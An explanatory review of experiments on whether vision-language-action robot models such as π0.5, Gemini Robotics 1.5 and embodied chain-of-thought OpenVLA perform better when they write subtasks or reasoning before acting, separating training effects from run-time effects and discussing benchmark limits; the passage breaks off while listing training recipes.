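# Does Reasoning Before Acting Help or Hurt Vision-Language-Action Models?

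## What reasoning before acting means for a robot model, and how its effect is measured

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025) define VLAs as models that generate actions from visual and linguistic input and are built on at least one large vision or language model already trained on internet-scale data. Researchers have applied VLAs to navigation and driving, but the work on reasoning mostly concerns manipulation, in which robot arms pick up, place, open and fold things.

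Many VLAs go straight from image to movement. Others first write a short text, such as "pick up the plate", and then act on it. The idea comes from chain-of-thought reasoning in language models, which solve many complex problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before answering. The benefit is less obvious for a robot. Writing takes time, a wrong sentence may lead to a wrong movement, and a model may benefit from training on such texts without needing to write any when it controls the robot. If the robot does write the text, a person or a monitoring program can read it before the arm moves, which is useful whether or not the text improves performance.

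### From camera image to motor command

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. At each moment the model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. Encoders convert these inputs into vectors of the same size, and a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, processes the resulting sequence. The large pre-trained part of the model, called the backbone, is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Its earlier training on web images and text helps the robot tell a plate from a pan. The developers then train the whole system to imitate demonstrations, which are recordings of robots carrying out tasks, often under a person's remote control. This training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded action, given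 the images and the instruction.

What comes out is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future motor commands. Developers produce it in one of two ways.

The older method has the model output movements as tokens, the same units it uses for text. OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters on which much of the reasoning research builds, describes a movement with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that each number is assigned to one of 256 bins and the model outputs the bin's label as a token, so each movement takes seven tokens. Newer schemes such as FAST compress a whole chunk of movements into a string of tokens, but the model must still produce those tokens one after another.

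π0 instead attaches a smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, which generates the whole chunk together by a method called flow matching. In training, the developers blend a recorded chunk A with random noise ε to obtain τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. On the robot, the expert starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in ten steps:

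A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 × v(A(τ), o)

Here o stands for everything the model observes, including the instruction, and v for the predicted direction. After ten steps the noise has become a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second of movement at 50 commands a second. Black, Brown and colleagues combine the two methods in the successor model, *π0.5*. They pre-train with FAST tokens because it makes training faster, and add the action expert in a later stage because it generates movements faster on the robot.

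Both methods can include reasoning text. With discrete tokens, the text comes before the action tokens in the sequence. With an action expert, the text becomes part of the context the expert uses to generate movements.

### One instruction, three designs

Suppose a robot stands in a kitchen with a plate, a bowl, a cup and a spoon on the counter, and somebody tells it to "put the dishes in the sink".

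In a direct-action design such as basic π0, the instruction is the only text involved. The model maps the images, joint angles and instruction to a chunk of actions, executes movements from it and takes new images. It must still determine somehow that the plate comes first, but it does so in internal vectors that nobody can read.

A subtask design inserts one short sentence. π0.5 first predicts what to do next and then moves on the basis of that prediction. In one trial in a home outside the training data, the subtasks it wrote for this chore included "pick up plate" and "put plate in the sink". Black and colleagues write the design as a product of two probabilities:

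π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

Here a is the action chunk, s the subtask and ℓ the overall instruction. The symbol o now covers only the images and joint positions, not the instruction. The same network computes both factors. The first factor does not contain ℓ, so the instruction about the dishes influences the arm only through the subtask. The model also updates its subtask less often than its movements, so the extra words add little overhead.

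Zawalski and colleagues designed embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT), in which the model writes out several steps before each action. It restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask, names a movement, gives the pixel position of the gripper, and lists the objects in view with the coordinates of a box around each. For the dishes, an invented example might run: the task is to put the dishes in the sink; the plan is to move to the plate, grasp it, carry it to the sink, release it and repeat; the subtask is to move to the plate, since the gripper is empty; the movement is left and down; the gripper is at (112, 87); the plate occupies the box from (60, 90) to (118, 140). The model then outputs the seven action tokens. Zawalski and colleagues report 350 tokens per step for ECoT, against 7 for plain OpenVLA. They reasoned that a plan alone would not help a robot much, and that naming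 positions would force the model to look carefully at the scene as well as think about it.

For π0.5, people labelled the robot recordings with subtasks by hand, whereas Zawalski and colleagues generated their training text automatically. Object detectors supplied the boxes, the robot's recorded motion over the next four time steps supplied the movement phrase, and the language model Gemini 1.0 wrote the plan and the explanations. Labelling the more than 2.5 million time steps in their dataset took seven days. Such automatic labels contain errors. They also transfer some knowledge from the labelling models, so a robot model trained on them learns more than how to reason step by step.

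Here, a design is checkable if the model writes readable text before acting and the action depends on that text. Direct-action models don't write any such text. Subtask and ECoT models do, but showing that their actions depend on it requires evidence. An ECoT model chooses an action using the instruction and images as well as its own reasoning, so it could in principle ignore the reasoning. In π0.5, the instruction affects the arm's movement only through the subtask, but the images affect it directly. If they show a dirty plate beside a sink full of soapy water, the model may put the plate in the sink whatever the subtask is.

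The text can also come from outside the VLA. Black and colleagues ran π0 with a separate vision-language model that broke a long task into short commands. A supervisor could read those commands just as well as text generated by the VLA itself.

### Training effect and run-time effect

A developer who adds reasoning to a VLA changes two things at once. The model learns to predict reasoning text during training, and it writes such text while the robot works. Let S(t,r) be the success rate, where t is 1 if the model trained on predicting reasoning text and 0 if it did not, and r is 1 if it writes such text at run time and 0 if it does not. The total gain then splits into two parts:

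S(1,1) − S(0,0) = [S(1,0) − S(0,0)] + [S(1,1) − S(1,0)]

The first bracket is the training effect: what the model gains from having studied reasoning text, even if it never writes a word on the job. The second is the run-time effect, the further change when the trained model does write. Take these invented success rates:

| | Writes no text at run time (r = 0) | Writes text at run time (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
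| Not trained on reasoning text (t = 0) | 50% | usually unmeasured |
| Trained on reasoning text (t = 1) | 62% | 70% |

Reasoning raises success by 20 points in total, 12 from training and 8 from writing. A developer who switched the text off would keep the 12 points and save the time that writing takes. If the trained model instead reached 72% without writing, rather than 62%, the total gain would still be 20 points, and a paper that reported only the 50% and the 70% would look the same. But writing would then lower success by 2 points, and nobody concerned only with performance would keep it. Whether developers would keep checkable designs therefore depends mainly on the second bracket, the effect of writing.

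Measuring S(1,0) requires a model that was trained on reasoning text but can still act without it. Turning off reasoning in an ordinary ECoT model is a poor test. If text preceded every action in training, the model may perform worse because the input is unfamiliar, which would make S(1,0) too low and the run-time effect too high. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, avoid this with reasoning dropout. They remove a random number of reasoning steps from each training example, sometimes all of them, so that the model learns to act both with and without reasoning. At run time, they start its output either at the reasoning or directly at the word that announces the action. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which presents a model called ERVLA, uses an explicit switch in the prompt for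 the same purpose.

Besides dropout, Chen and colleagues tried training on reasoning first and actions afterwards, and training on both at the same time, in separate examples. Each method gives its own value of S(1,0), and these values may differ, so a training effect is specific to the training method used.

The π0.5 paper tests three of the four combinations of training and running a model with or without subtasks. It compares the full model with a version that was trained on subtask examples but skips the subtask at run time, and with a version that has no subtasks in training or at run time.

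The remaining cell, S(0,1), would require a model to reason in writing without having trained on reasoning text for robots. Large language models can do something like this when a user asks them to think step by step, but VLAs rarely can. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to the relatively small language backbones of open VLAs, and Chen and colleagues also observe that prompting alone does not usually bring out reasoning in these models. The nearest substitute is an external planner, such as a separate model that sends short commands to π0, which had learned to follow such commands but not to compose them. GPT-4 and a human expert each served as planner in the π0.5 experiments too, but the part of π0.5 that moved the arm had already trained on subtasks, so those trials test the effect of changing who writes the text while the training stays the same.

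We could also split the total gain in the other order, starting with the benefit of writing for a model not trained on reasoning text, S(0,1) − S(0,0). The two brackets would then generally have different sizes, but we can't calculate them because the cell for S(0,1) is empty. The run-time effect defined here is the benefit of writing for a model that has already learned from reasoning text, which is the relevant quantity for a developer deciding whether to leave the text switched on.

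Much of the published evidence has a weaker form, in which a new reasoning model beats some other team's model that does not reason. Call the reasoning model A and the rival B. Their difference is

S_A(1,1) − S_B(0,0) = [S_A(1,1) − S_A(0,0)] + [S_A(0,0) − S_B(0,0)]

The last bracket covers differences in the backbone, the robot data, the way the model produces actions and the length of training, none of which involve reasoning. If A leads by 20 points, but would have led by 25 without any reasoning, then reasoning lowered its score by 5 points. The comparison doesn't show this loss, or how much of reasoning's effect comes from training and how much from run time.

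Zawalski and colleagues retrained OpenVLA without reasoning on the same robot data as their ECoT model, so comparing the two models measures the two effects of reasoning together, though not separately. Their comparison of ECoT with RT-2-X is less useful. RT-2-X is a closed model with 55 billion parameters that had trained on additional robot data, so the gap mixes the effect of reasoning with those of size and data. The comparison between π0.5 and an improved π0 has a similar problem. The developers had brought the improved π0's action training close to that of π0.5, but it lacked both the subtask examples and the web images and captions, so the gap doesn't show the effect of either one alone. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* makes the more general complaint that teams tie their choice of reasoning to a particular architecture and training objective,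 which makes it hard to tell what improves control.

Even careful comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on reasoning first, it received 100,000 extra training steps in simulation before the 200,000 steps on actions, so part of its advantage could come from longer training. But some of their models did almost as well after 100,000 steps as after 200,000, so the extra steps probably explain little of the advantage.

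### Test beds, scores and chance

Most comparisons use a handful of benchmarks. LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or turning on a stove. Running thousands of trials on it is easy, but its scenes vary little between training and test, and a model can succeed by learning patterns specific to the benchmark. Scores are now so high that they leave almost no room to see an effect from reasoning at run time. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% for one model on the four standard LIBERO suites.

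*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) alters the same tasks and reports results for seven kinds of change: camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and the layout of objects. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants and describes the official protocol, in which a model trains only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and attempts each variant once. The model that scored 96.75% on LIBERO scored 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. Its score was 94.92% under changed lighting but only 60.77% from unfamiliar starting poses, a weakness that a better verbal plan would not obviously fix.

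VLABench, also simulated, places more emphasis on testing whether a model understands meaning. One of its tracks resembles the training data, while others require common sense, following indirectly worded instructions or handling new categories of object. If reasoning text helps a robot work out what someone wants, the benefit should be easier to see on VLABench than on plain LIBERO.

BridgeData V2 is a dataset of 60,000 demonstrations on a real, inexpensive robot arm, the WidowX. Researchers train models on it and then test them on the same kind of arm, with unseen objects, new spatial relations or targets at unusual heights. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 real trials for each method. Physical Intelligence tested its mobile robots in three real homes that had contributed no training data, but it compared versions of π0.5 in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where conditions are easier to repeat.

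Some of the scores from these places are success rates, the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task. Others are progress scores, which give credit for partial completion. In the π0.5 tests, the robot has to put four dishes in the sink, and it earns one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it, for a total of eight. A robot that puts away three dishes and never touches the fourth in all ten trials scores 75% on progress and 0% on success. The split into training and run-time effects works with either measure, but a gain of ten percentage points in progress is not comparable with the same gain in success, so the two should not be averaged.

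Real trials are slow, so researchers run few of them. For the π0.5 comparisons, Black and colleagues normally ran ten trials of each of four tasks, or 40 per version of the model, and alternated between versions so that changes in the room would affect all of them alike. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Even with 40 trials per version, the uncertainty can be larger than the effect. In the invented example above, writing before acting raised success from 62% to 70%, and that 8-point gain would have a margin of error of about 21 points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take roughly 270 trials per version.

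Progress scores reduce the problem but do not remove it. A score with partial credit never varies more than an all-or-nothing score with the same average, and usually varies less. However, the eight points in a trial are not independent observations, because a robot that cannot grip plates will lose several points for that one reason. Forty trials can be enough to detect a large training effect but can easily miss a modest run-time effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" between a model that writes out its reasoning and one that does not is weak evidence that writing it out is useless.

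Simulation removes most of this uncertainty. Chen and colleagues ran 13,500 simulated episodes per model and report standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 points for their tests on the real arm. The simulation figure covers only chance variation between episodes, not the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed. Nor does it show whether an effect found in simulation will also appear in a real kitchen.

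## Real-robot ablations by the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5

The developers of two large VLAs have removed the reasoning from their own models to test whether it helps a real robot. Physical Intelligence did this with π0.5 in April 2025, and Google DeepMind with Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025. Both teams found that the robot got further through its tasks when the model wrote a short text before acting. A less expected result was that a version of π0.5 that had trained on subtasks but wrote none at run time did better than three versions that worked from written subtasks.

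### How π0.5 learned to choose a subtask

In π0.5, the instruction ℓ reaches the arm only through the subtask s:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

After π0.5 writes the subtask "pick up the spoon", its input for generating the next movement is the same whether somebody asked for the spoon to go in the sink or in a drawer. That input includes the destination only once the model writes the next subtask. π0.5 also uses all four of the robot's cameras to choose a subtask but leaves out the rear-facing one when it generates movements.

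Because s is a short text, researchers can have a different model or a person write it without changing the arm's controller, then compare the scores.

Black and colleagues used mostly the hand-labelled robot recordings to teach the model to write subtasks. It also learned to output boxes around the relevant objects before naming the subtask.

A later stage of training added a smaller set of examples that the developers call verbal instructions. To make them, an expert told a robot that was already running a trained controller which subtask to do next at each step. Whereas the labels describe what a robot was doing in a demonstration, the verbal instructions reflect what the trained robot could manage. They made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for mobile robots but turned out to be important.

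### Seven ways to supply the subtask

The test used four chores: putting dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and making a bed. The rooms were new to the model, but all four chores appeared in its training data. Black and colleagues compared seven versions of the model, which differed in their training or in who or what chose the subtask. "HL" in the versions' names stands for "high-level", the developers' term for choosing subtasks.

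| Version | Trained on subtasks? | Who writes the subtask at run time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full π0.5 | Yes | The model | Best |
| Implicit HL | Yes | Nobody | Second-best model |
| Human HL | Yes | An expert person | Below full π0.5 |
| No web data | Yes | A planner trained without web images and text | Significantly worse |
| No verbal instructions | Yes, from labels only | A planner trained without the expert's commands | Significantly worse |
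| No HL | No | Nobody | Significantly worse |
| GPT-4 | Yes | GPT-4, choosing from a list of common labels | Worst |

Black and colleagues give the scores and error bars only in a bar chart, so the table shows the ranking they state in words. They don't rank the three "significantly worse" versions against each other, and it's unclear whether "second best model" counts the human expert.

### Second place without writing a subtask

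Of the four cells introduced earlier, full π0.5 gives S(1,1), implicit HL gives S(1,0) and no HL gives S(0,0). Full π0.5 and implicit HL are the same trained network, but for implicit HL the developers skipped the choice of subtask and used the whole instruction as the subtask, so the model computed π(a | o, s = ℓ). The gap between full π0.5 and implicit HL is therefore a run-time effect, and the gap between implicit HL and no HL is a training effect.

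Black and colleagues conclude that writing subtasks helps, but that a significant portion of the benefit comes simply from training on them. Implicit HL, which trains on subtasks but does not write them when the robot acts, finished second. A developer could therefore turn the subtasks off after training and keep much of the gain, losing only the difference between first and second place. This means performance alone may not give developers enough reason to keep their models writing readable text.

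The size of that difference is unclear. Black and colleagues describe the no-HL, no-web-data and no-verbal-instruction versions as significantly worse, but they don't call the gap between first and second place significant. Each version had about 40 trials. Assuming that scores on single trials had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between two versions would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. A measured run-time gain of 5 points could therefore easily be chance, and a real gain of 10 points could easily go undetected.

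The comparison may also make writing out the subtask look more useful than it is. Black and colleagues say they trained the arm's controller with subtask labels as input, but implicit HL received an instruction for an entire chore. If the controller had seen few such instructions paired with movements, part of implicit HL's worse performance came from unfamiliar input rather than from the missing subtask. Reasoning dropout, which gives a model practice in acting without the text, would have reduced this problem.

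On the other hand, results on these chores may understate how useful written subtasks are elsewhere. All four chores were familiar from training, and the images usually show what remains to be done. A robot that has learned to put dishes in a sink can look for a dish that isn't in the sink yet. A written subtask might help more when a request is unfamiliar or its steps must follow a particular order, because training and the images would then give the robot less guidance.

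The training effect also covers more than the subtask labels. The no-HL version was trained without any high-level data, which seems to mean that it also lacked the expert's verbal instructions and probably the object boxes. The experiment shows that these kinds of supervision together help a robot that writes nothing, but it can't show which of them are responsible.

The results for individual chores are harder to interpret than the average. In their appendix, Black and colleagues call high-level inference critical for putting items in a drawer and dishes in a sink, because the score dropped substantially for the no-HL version. But that version lacked both the subtask training and the run-time subtasks, so the drop measures both effects together. The comparison with implicit HL would show whether writing subtasks at run time is critical, but their discussion of individual chores doesn't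 mention it. Later in the same paragraph, they list the dishes among the chores less sensitive to the choice of planner. They may have meant making the bed, the only chore their discussion otherwise leaves out.

### When a written subtask makes things worse

In the same ranking, Implicit HL, which runs without subtasks, beat the planner trained without web data, the planner trained without verbal instructions, and GPT-4. In all three cases, the arm did worse with written subtasks than it would have done with the bare instruction. Written subtasks can therefore help or hurt at run time depending on their quality, and mediocre ones can be worse than none.

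This follows from the formula. If the planner writes "pick up the cup" when the cup is already in the sink, the controller has only the images and that misleading sentence to act on. Making the arm depend on the text makes the text useful to a supervisor, but it also passes the planner's mistakes to the arm.

GPT-4, which had general knowledge of kitchens but no training on this robot, performed worst even though the developers gave it a description of the task and a list of the most common subtask labels to choose from. The planner trained without verbal instructions also performed significantly worse than the full model, despite having trained on other robot data. It lacked the examples in which an expert commanded the trained robot directly. This suggests that a useful subtask must be one the controller can carry out from the robot's current position, not just a sensible description of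 the chore.

The results on web data are harder to reconcile. In a separate experiment on the same four chores, Black and colleagues removed web data from the training of the whole model and found no significant difference. When they compared planners, one trained without web data was significantly worse. They conclude that web data helps mainly with choosing subtasks. But the model in the first experiment presumably had to choose its own subtasks too, so it should have shown the same weakness. A planner may work better with the controller it trained alongside, or, with about 40 trials per version, one of the two results may be partly due to chance.

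### Why the model beat the human expert

The developers intended the human expert as an upper bound on a planner's performance, but full π0.5 scored higher. Poor planning therefore probably did not limit the robot's performance much on these chores. If the model had often chosen the wrong next step, an expert who chose correctly should have raised the score.

Human commands were probably not a true upper bound on performance, and the model's higher score doesn't show that it understands housework better than a person does. The planner and the controller trained together on the same labels, and Black and colleagues think the planner learned strategies that help the controller succeed. A person might give a reasonable command that the controller executes badly, react late, or vary the wording. The gap could also be due to chance, since the text doesn't report whether it was statistically significant.

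The expert in this test wrote every subtask. The experiment did not include a supervisor who read the model's own subtasks and stopped an occasional bad one.

Black and colleagues report that the model is easily sidetracked when choosing subtasks, and give the example of a robot that opened and closed a drawer several times while putting items away. In a normal run in one of the test homes, the model wrote subtasks to pull out the top right drawer, pick up the tongs, put them in the drawer and push the drawer shut. The formula for choosing each subtask includes only the current observation and the instruction, with no record of what the model has already done, and a closed drawer looks much the same before and after the tongs go in. The developers describe the model's context as modest and suggest adding memory.

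The progress score may hide some of this behaviour. A robot earns one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer, and the scoring rules include no deduction for repeating a step. A person or a simple program that watched for repeats would easily spot the loop in the written subtasks.

### Two levels of text in Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind built its VLA from Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan et al., 2025) describes one set of weights that controls three robots: ALOHA, which has two arms and works mostly at a table; a robot with two Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. In an optional "thinking" mode, the model writes reasoning text and adds it to its context before it outputs an action.

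The text has two levels. One names a step that takes a few seconds, much like a subtask in π0.5. The other describes the motion, such as moving the gripper to the left or closing it. In one recorded run, as Apollo packs objects into a white bag, the model writes that the next step is to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and then that the left arm moves forward. Some motion descriptions are much longer and cover both arms, the wrists, where the robot looks and how its body turns.

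The model may also interpret the request before choosing a step or a motion. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of sorting laundry by colour. The model first works out that white clothes belong in the white bin and other colours in the black one. It then chooses a step, putting a red sweater in the black bin, and a motion, bringing the sweater closer to make it easier to pick up.

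This design is closer to ECoT than to π0.5 in that it describes movements as well as subtasks and adds the text to the instruction instead of replacing the instruction. The model can therefore still use the original request when it chooses an action, so a bad sentence doesn't necessarily make the action completely wrong. But this also means a supervisor can be less sure that the arm will do what the sentence describes.

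### Thinking on and thinking off

To measure what the text contributes, Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran the model on a set of multi-step tasks with thinking on and off, alternating between the two versions on the same robot. Their scoring tables list 31 of these tasks: eight for ALOHA, nine for the Franka arms and fourteen for Apollo.

Most of the tasks string simple actions together, and many require a fixed order. In one, ALOHA must open the middle drawer, then the left, then the right. It scores 0.3 for the first drawer, 0.6 for the first two and 1.0 for all three, but 0 if it doesn't open the middle drawer first. When Apollo must pack a bag of gummy bears and then a stress ball, it scores at least 0.9 for packing them in the right order and 0.3 for packing both in the wrong order. A few instructions, such as "pack all the gifts", leave the robot to choose the steps.

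Abdolmaleki and colleagues report a "sizable improvement" in progress with thinking on. As with π0.5, the values are in charts, one for progress and another in the appendix for success rates. In their discussion, they don't quantify the gain or give the number of trials.

The Google experiment switches thinking off in a model that was trained to think, so the effects of that training remain and the comparison measures only the run-time effect, S(1,1) − S(1,0). The experiment has no version trained without reasoning text, so we can't tell how much such training helped the model when it wrote nothing. The π0.5 experiment included such a version and showed that training accounted for much of the gain. The Google experiment neither confirms nor contradicts that finding.

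The score with thinking turned off may also be too low, because a model trained to act after reading its own text may do worse without it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues do not explain how they prepared the model to act without thinking. If its training included little of this, some of the measured gain reflects the unfamiliar condition rather than a benefit of thinking.

They attribute the gain to thinking splitting one difficult translation into two easier ones. Without thinking, the model must interpret a request such as "sort the clothes", look at the scene and control the arm all at once. With thinking, it first turns the request into a short description of a movement, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes. The Gemini backbone already handles this kind of language and vision problem well. The model then turns the description into motor commands, which is a simpler mapping to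 learn.

The explanation is plausible for these tasks, since a sentence about the next step should help the robot keep three drawers in the right order. But a higher score with thinking on doesn't show that this explanation is right, because the improvement could have two other causes. The text also gives the model more computation before each action, and it may serve as a record of which step the robot has reached.

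They also differ in what they imply for other tasks. If the text mainly keeps track of the order of steps, it should do little for a robot that has only one thing to pick up. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that the advantage is particularly evident in longer tasks, and they present a comparison only for the multi-step set. Most of the 230 tasks in their benchmark are short, so the result is best read as evidence about multi-step tasks.

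They also report observations from single runs. Once Apollo has gripped the tennis ball, the text changes from picking up the ball to putting it in the bag, without a separate program to detect the successful grasp. When a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left, the next text is about picking it up with the left hand. In both examples the text keeps up with events, which a supervisor relying on it would need. The text may not have caused the recovery of the bottle, though, because the model could also see it.

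Google's gain sounds larger, but without the numbers, only the wording of the two developers' descriptions can be compared. The experiments also differ: π0.5 did four familiar household chores and wrote only subtasks, while the Google robots followed many ordered instructions and the model also described its motions.

### Adding a separate planner

Google DeepMind also tested using a different model for most of the planning. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for embodied reasoning) is a vision-language model that answers questions and writes plans but doesn't output motor commands. In the combined system, it divides the user's request into steps and passes each one to the VLA in ordinary language. It uses the cameras to detect when a step is complete, and it can search the web.

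Suppose a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. With permission, the planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the VLA an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this into smaller steps, starting with picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may also generate descriptions of the motions. A supervisor could read the planner's instruction, the VLA's text or both.

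Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the VLA on eight long tasks, four on ALOHA and four on the Franka arms. They ran it alone with thinking on, with the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner, and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner. The VLA alone reached at most 44% progress on any task. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, progress was often near 80%, and on the more complex tasks it was almost twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

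Part of the gap comes from abilities that the VLA lacks. Sorting rubbish by local rules, picking out the ingredients for a mushroom risotto and setting aside food for somebody with a nut allergy all required a web search, which the VLA could not have run however good its planning text was. Two other tasks required the robot to remember an arrangement of objects and restore it or swap it. Another reason, according to the developers, is that the VLA is the smaller model and they optimised it mainly for producing actions. They don't say whether the VLA had thinking turned on when it worked with a planner, so we can't tell from this test whether its own text still helps when a stronger model writes the plan.

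The comparison between the two planners is more informative, because both arrangements used the same VLA. The developers sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA unable to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
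| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Failures fell by 22.5 points, and planning accounts for 16.5 of those. The VLA's own failures also fell, from 13% to 9%, although the VLA had not changed. Clearer instructions may have made its tasks easier, or the better plans may have left objects in more convenient places. This smaller drop could also be chance, since the table has no error margins.

A difference of this size grows over a long task. If each step failed independently and the robot could never retry, it would complete a three-step task 17% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% of the time with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The planner can retry, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Because failures compound, a system can score near 80% on progress but complete the whole task much less often.

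The planner writes its instruction before the arm moves, so a reader can check it and has some chance of catching a mistake. In the table, wrong instructions made up more than half of all failures with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about two fifths with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. As the planner improves, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from the arm's movements, and a reader can't tell from a correct instruction that the gripper is about to drop something.

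Both developers found that off-the-shelf models planned poorly. GPT-4 ranked last among the planners tested with π0.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed at planning roughly three times as often as a model adapted to robotics. Physical Intelligence got its best result when one network both chose the subtasks and moved the arm, while Google DeepMind did best with separate models for planning and acting. The tasks probably explain much of this difference, since Physical Intelligence tested chores like putting a plate in a sink, which don't require the web searches that some of Google DeepMind's tasks did.

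Google's most exact figures for thinking on and off come from testing only the planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, on questions about images and videos, without a robot. Thinking raised its average score on 15 benchmarks from 56.7 to 62.8. It helped on 13 of them, most on a set of questions about spatial relations, where the score rose from 57.7 to 79.3. On BLINK, a test of image understanding, the score fell from 65.2 to 57.8.

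It also fell slightly on Point-Bench, which tests pointing at things in a picture. Writing first lowered the score more, from 76.5 to 70.9, on the part of that test about affordances, the places where one can grasp or use an object. A robot arm needs a similar skill, such as finding the handle of a mug. These scores are on pictures, so they offer only a hint about control, but they fit the idea that text helps more with working out what to do than with finding precise positions.

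### What outsiders can check

All the results in this section come from companies that tested their own products, chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and ran the trials. Black and colleagues removed episodes cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes, and kept the number of trials similar across versions. Removing cancelled episodes is normal practice with real robots, but it leaves some room for judgement about which runs count. Developers also tend to tune the full system more carefully than the reduced versions, which favours the full system.

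The companies' interests help to show which results deserve more trust. Parada presents thinking before acting as a main feature of the new model, so a large gain from it suited Google DeepMind. Physical Intelligence had designed π0.5 around written subtasks, so it had little reason to exaggerate its finding that the model came second without them.

An independent team could measure the run-time effect with the trained model and a robot by turning the reasoning text on and off. To measure the training effect, it would have to train a second model on the same data without the reasoning text. Neither company has made its full training data public, which for π0.5 includes about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with the subtask labels and the expert's commands.

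For Google's VLA, even the simpler check requires the company's permission. Google DeepMind's web page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists the model as a private preview for partners. The planner was easier to get, because Google offered Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to developers through its public API from the day it was announced. Google has since released newer planners, including the one in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. An outside team could pair such a planner with an open VLA and repeat the planner comparison, but this would not test the effect of the thinking text that Google's VLA produces.

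## Controlled experiments on why embodied chain-of-thought helps

University researchers have used smaller open models and public robot recordings, which lets them train a separate version of a model for each explanation they want to test. Most of their experiments, like the π0.5 experiment, show a sizable training effect. The run-time effect varies between experiments. It was close to zero on one simulated benchmark, but on a real arm, switching the text off lowered performance by 17 percentage points.

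### The 2024 experiment

Zawalski and colleagues wanted OpenVLA to handle objects and instructions missing from its training data, without recording new demonstrations. They added automatically generated reasoning text to the recordings in BridgeData V2. A vision-language model first described each scene, and an object detector searched for the objects in that description. Gemini 1.0 then generated reasoning from the instruction, the description and the list of recorded movements.

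The movement phrase comes from the robot's recorded motion, so it is a rough version of the action the model has to produce. Learning to write "move left" therefore also trains the model to choose an action, while the boxes only describe the picture.

The text runs from the overall plan down to the positions of objects. Zawalski and colleagues chose this order because it seemed sensible, and they did not exhaustively test alternatives.

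From the camera angle used in training, ECoT succeeded in 66% of trials and OpenVLA in 44%. From an unfamiliar angle, ECoT succeeded in 64% and OpenVLA in 30%. ECoT's gains of 22 and 34 points average to the reported 28 points, which combines the training effect with the run-time effect.

The researchers also let people correct the model's reasoning on the hardest tasks, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. ECoT succeeded on these tasks only 32% of the time without help. A person could interrupt once per trial with a remark like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the model's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot acted on the rewritten reasoning for the next five steps. Success rose by 48 points, to about 80%. OpenVLA and RT-2-X received similar corrections through their instructions and gained less.

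ECoT's actions respond to its text, at least when a person changes it. But the person also supplied information the model lacked. The experiment therefore shows that better text improves performance, but not whether the text the model writes unaided helps the robot.

### Three explanations and a training recipe for each

Chen and colleagues studied that question in 2025. Four of the seven had also worked on the original ECoT paper, so a finding that robots don't need the text would count against their earlier method. The team considered three explanations.

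One possible explanation is that reasoning supervision improves the model's internal representations. To write down where a carrot is, the network has to encode its position in internal vectors, which the part that produces actions can then use. If so, the model should keep most of the benefit even when it writes out no reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that the text makes learning easier by breaking it into stages. Going from "move left" to a motor command is simple, so a model that sees the phrase during training can learn this step first and work up to the full mapping from image to command, instead of memorising solutions.

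The last explanation is that reasoning helps by giving the model more computation before it acts. Every extra token passes through the network, so a model that generates 300 tokens computes far more than one that generates none. If so, the meaning of the tokens would matter little.

Each explanation suggests a different way to train:

- **Pre-training.** The model first learns only to write reasoning and then learns only to act. Any benefit must come through what the first stage left in the network.
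- **Co-training.** The model learns both at once, but each example contains either reasoning or an action. The action never follows any reasoning text.
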